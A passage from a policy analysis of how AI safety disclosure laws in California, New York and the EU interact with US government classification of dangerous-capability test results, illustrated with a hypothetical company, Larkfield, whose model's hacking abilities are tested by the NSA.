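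The Trump administration has acted on roughly this basis. Its June order classifies a benchmark but leaves companies free to publish their own rules and tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework while withholding the details of the cryptographic weaknesses. Arnold and Llerena support a similar division of work on policy grounds. They expect the federal government to lead on national security threats, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to do so. They also want public debate about many of the risks, and point out that most of the experts who made sense of the Hugging Face breach worked outside government.

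The weakness of this view is that procedures and capabilities overlap. A threshold such as "can attack a well-defended network without human help" is a rule, but a company discloses a capability when it announces that its model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this when it said Astra had reached a "critical" cyber threshold. The NSA has a classified threshold for the same kind of ability. If OpenAI had learned of Astra's abilities only from the NSA's benchmark, it might not have been free to tell anyone.

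### Disclosure laws as a route to secrecy

The pessimistic view is that these laws make classification more likely. SB 53 gives companies a confidential channel to officials and lets them redact what they publish on national security grounds. Companies and officials could get used to a system in which the important information goes to the state and the public gets a summary.

No prominent critic seems to have argued this in full, but Arnold and Llerena make part of the argument. They find it "confusing" that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal models, and warn that the reports are much less useful if they never leave a state agency.

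Under SB 53, California could also stop receiving incident reports. The state can choose to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, and the California Legislature specified that the federal rule does not have to require any report to California. A Department of War official is designing a reporting process. If Washington made that process compulsory and California accepted it, the reports could go only to a defence official. California could later withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule became weaker than its own.

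So far there is little sign that companies have used the laws to withhold information on national security grounds. OpenAI marked no redactions in its framework, and Anthropic did not cite national security for any of the redactions METR examined in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The public does not receive the internal-use reports, but before SB 53 neither the public nor any state official would have received them.

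### A hypothetical case: Washington classifies a test result

Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, is about to release a new model in the spring of 2027. Larkfield has promised in its framework that only vetted customers will be able to use a model's hacking abilities if the model can break into 10 of 20 practice networks. In Larkfield's own test, the model breaks into eight. The NSA then runs its classified benchmark and finds that the model can disable a type of control system used in power grids. It classifies this result and tells a few Larkfield employees who have clearances. Larkfield has also signed a testing agreement that forbids it to disclose the result.

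The classification order covers the NSA's result and any Larkfield document that repeats it, but not Larkfield's own score of eight, the practice networks or the framework. Officials could ask Larkfield to keep those secret too, but the company could refuse.

SB 53 requires Larkfield to summarize, in its transparency report, the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework doesn't mention federal tests, Larkfield can argue that this duty doesn't cover the NSA's work, and leave it out without redacting anything. If the framework promises federal testing of every model, the result belongs in the report, but Larkfield may redact it to protect national security or comply with federal law.

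Larkfield would then have to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy permits. A note might read, "We have omitted the result of one government evaluation." If the existence of the test were also classified, there might be no note. Larkfield would also have to keep the unredacted text for five years, but federal rules forbid a company to store classified documents in an ordinary office. It would need an approved facility, or an argument that federal law overrides the duty to keep the text.

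SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. If a court regarded Larkfield's testing agreement as such a contract, Larkfield could rely on it to omit information without giving the explanation that a redaction requires.

The words "to the extent" and "strictly" narrow the exception. An agreement that covers only the NSA's result would not excuse Larkfield from publishing its own score. But Larkfield negotiates its own federal contracts, and if it agreed to a broader ban covering "all information on the model's cyber capabilities", it could escape much more of the state law without California having any say in the terms. A court might refuse to honour a term that a company had accepted simply to avoid SB 53, though the Act does not require it to refuse.

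The Act also does not apply where federal law preempts it. This clause adds little, since the US Constitution already makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Some disclosures of classified information are federal crimes, so California cannot require a company to make them. The clause would not cover an informal request from the White House, which has no legal force.

**The ban on false statements.** Suppose Larkfield writes that the model "scored below our threshold for dangerous cyber abilities". The sentence is true, but it is arguably a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because Larkfield knows about the power grids and its readers do not. Secrecy rules can excuse Larkfield for not disclosing the NSA's result, but they do not require it to reassure people. Its safest course is to report its own score, add that the score does not reflect all the evidence, and draw no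 general conclusion.

Enforcing the ban would be difficult. The Attorney General would have to learn that the classified result existed and then prove in open court what Larkfield knew. The federal government could ask the court to exclude the evidence as a state secret.

Larkfield's own staff also use the model, so the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so Larkfield could not withhold information from this summary by invoking national security on its own judgment. It would have to rely on the clause on contracts or the one on federal law. This may make little difference in practice, because Larkfield writes the summary and can keep it short.

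New York's law has no known exception for federal contracts, so the testing agreement alone would not excuse Larkfield. The company would probably have to redact the result and explain the redaction as far as possible. Because companies are likely to post one report for both states, Californians could also learn that a result was withheld, which California law would have let Larkfield hide.

**The European Union.** Measure 7.7 of the Code would let Larkfield leave the classified result out of its Model Report. A request from officials would not be enough to justify the omission, and a nondisclosure agreement not backed by law probably wouldn't be either. The difference between classification and voluntary withholding matters most here. If Anthropic or OpenAI sold European customers one of the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, it probably could not omit a relevant test result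 from the Model Report merely because it had agreed with the US government to keep the result secret.

Larkfield would also have to explain to the AI Office why the model's risk is acceptable. It could not do so honestly while ignoring what it knew about power grids, and the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers. The national security exception is in the Code but not in the Act's list of duties for these models, and nobody has yet tested whether the exception would protect a company that refused a formal demand for the result.

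| | The public | State officials | The AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The NSA's result | Nothing, or a note that a result is missing | The same, unless Washington gives someone clearance and access | Nothing, though Larkfield may not mislead the Office about the risk |
| Larkfield's score of eight | A summary | A summary, and the full result if the Attorney General demands it | The score, the method, the tasks and random samples |
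| The promise to restrict hacking abilities at ten | As much as Larkfield publishes | The same | The exact rule and the reasons for it |
| Ways to check the model's abilities | Tests by outsiders after release | The same | Its own evaluation of the model |

The AI Office's power to test the model may matter more than anything in Larkfield's report. Classifying a result does not change what the model can do, so a skilled enough European team could discover the problem with power grids itself. To prevent that, Washington would have to restrict access to the model, perhaps with another export-control letter. Whether the unpublished testing rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments is one of the open questions Conner lists.

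The public might also infer that someone had found a danger. If Larkfield restricted the model's hacking abilities even though its score was below ten, customers would notice a safeguard that the published rule did not require. A precise public rule makes this inference possible, which gives officials a reason to prefer vague rules.

### Which view the evidence supports

The events of 2026 best fit the view that published safety frameworks and classification can coexist. Federal secrecy grew in the same months that the leading companies published fuller frameworks, and neither visibly slowed the other. The legal texts also allow for both. Formal classification overrides the publication requirements in California, New York and the EU Code, so those requirements cannot prevent it. But the government cannot use the classification order on a company's own rules and tests unless it owns or controls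 them.

Publication partly counteracts classification. Larkfield's score and threshold would stay public after the NSA classified its own result, and the AI Office would know much more. Most of this effect comes from the EU, because state officials receive too little information to be a separate source of knowledge. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is the best real example of a public threshold revealing a dangerous ability, and it was voluntary.

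There is less evidence that disclosure laws promote secrecy. The White House set up its classified testing process through its own order and did not use the states' confidential channels. The clause on federal contracts is still a flaw, because it lets two parties to a private agreement set aside a public duty. California could fix much of this by requiring any company that relies on the clause to say so publicly, unless federal law forbids that disclosure.

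Coexistence could also break down without any change in the law if companies stopped running their own dangerous-capability tests. Government tests may become better than the companies' because government testers have classified information that companies lack. If Larkfield stopped testing hacking ability and wrote that it "relies on federal evaluators", the government would have the only results and could classify them all. Larkfield's framework would still be on its website, but the company would have almost nothing about hacking ability to summarize in its transparency report.

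The pessimistic view would be stronger if companies dropped their own cyber tests in favour of the NSA's, replaced public thresholds with references to classified ones, or cited national security for redactions that a cleared reviewer found unnecessary. The hopeful view would gain support if officials gave up an attempt to restrict information because a state law had already made it public, or if a state used a company's report to challenge a federal decision. Outsiders could find most of this evidence in published documents and court records, but they could not count how often companies rely on the federal-contract clause, because SB 53 does not require anyone to record its use.
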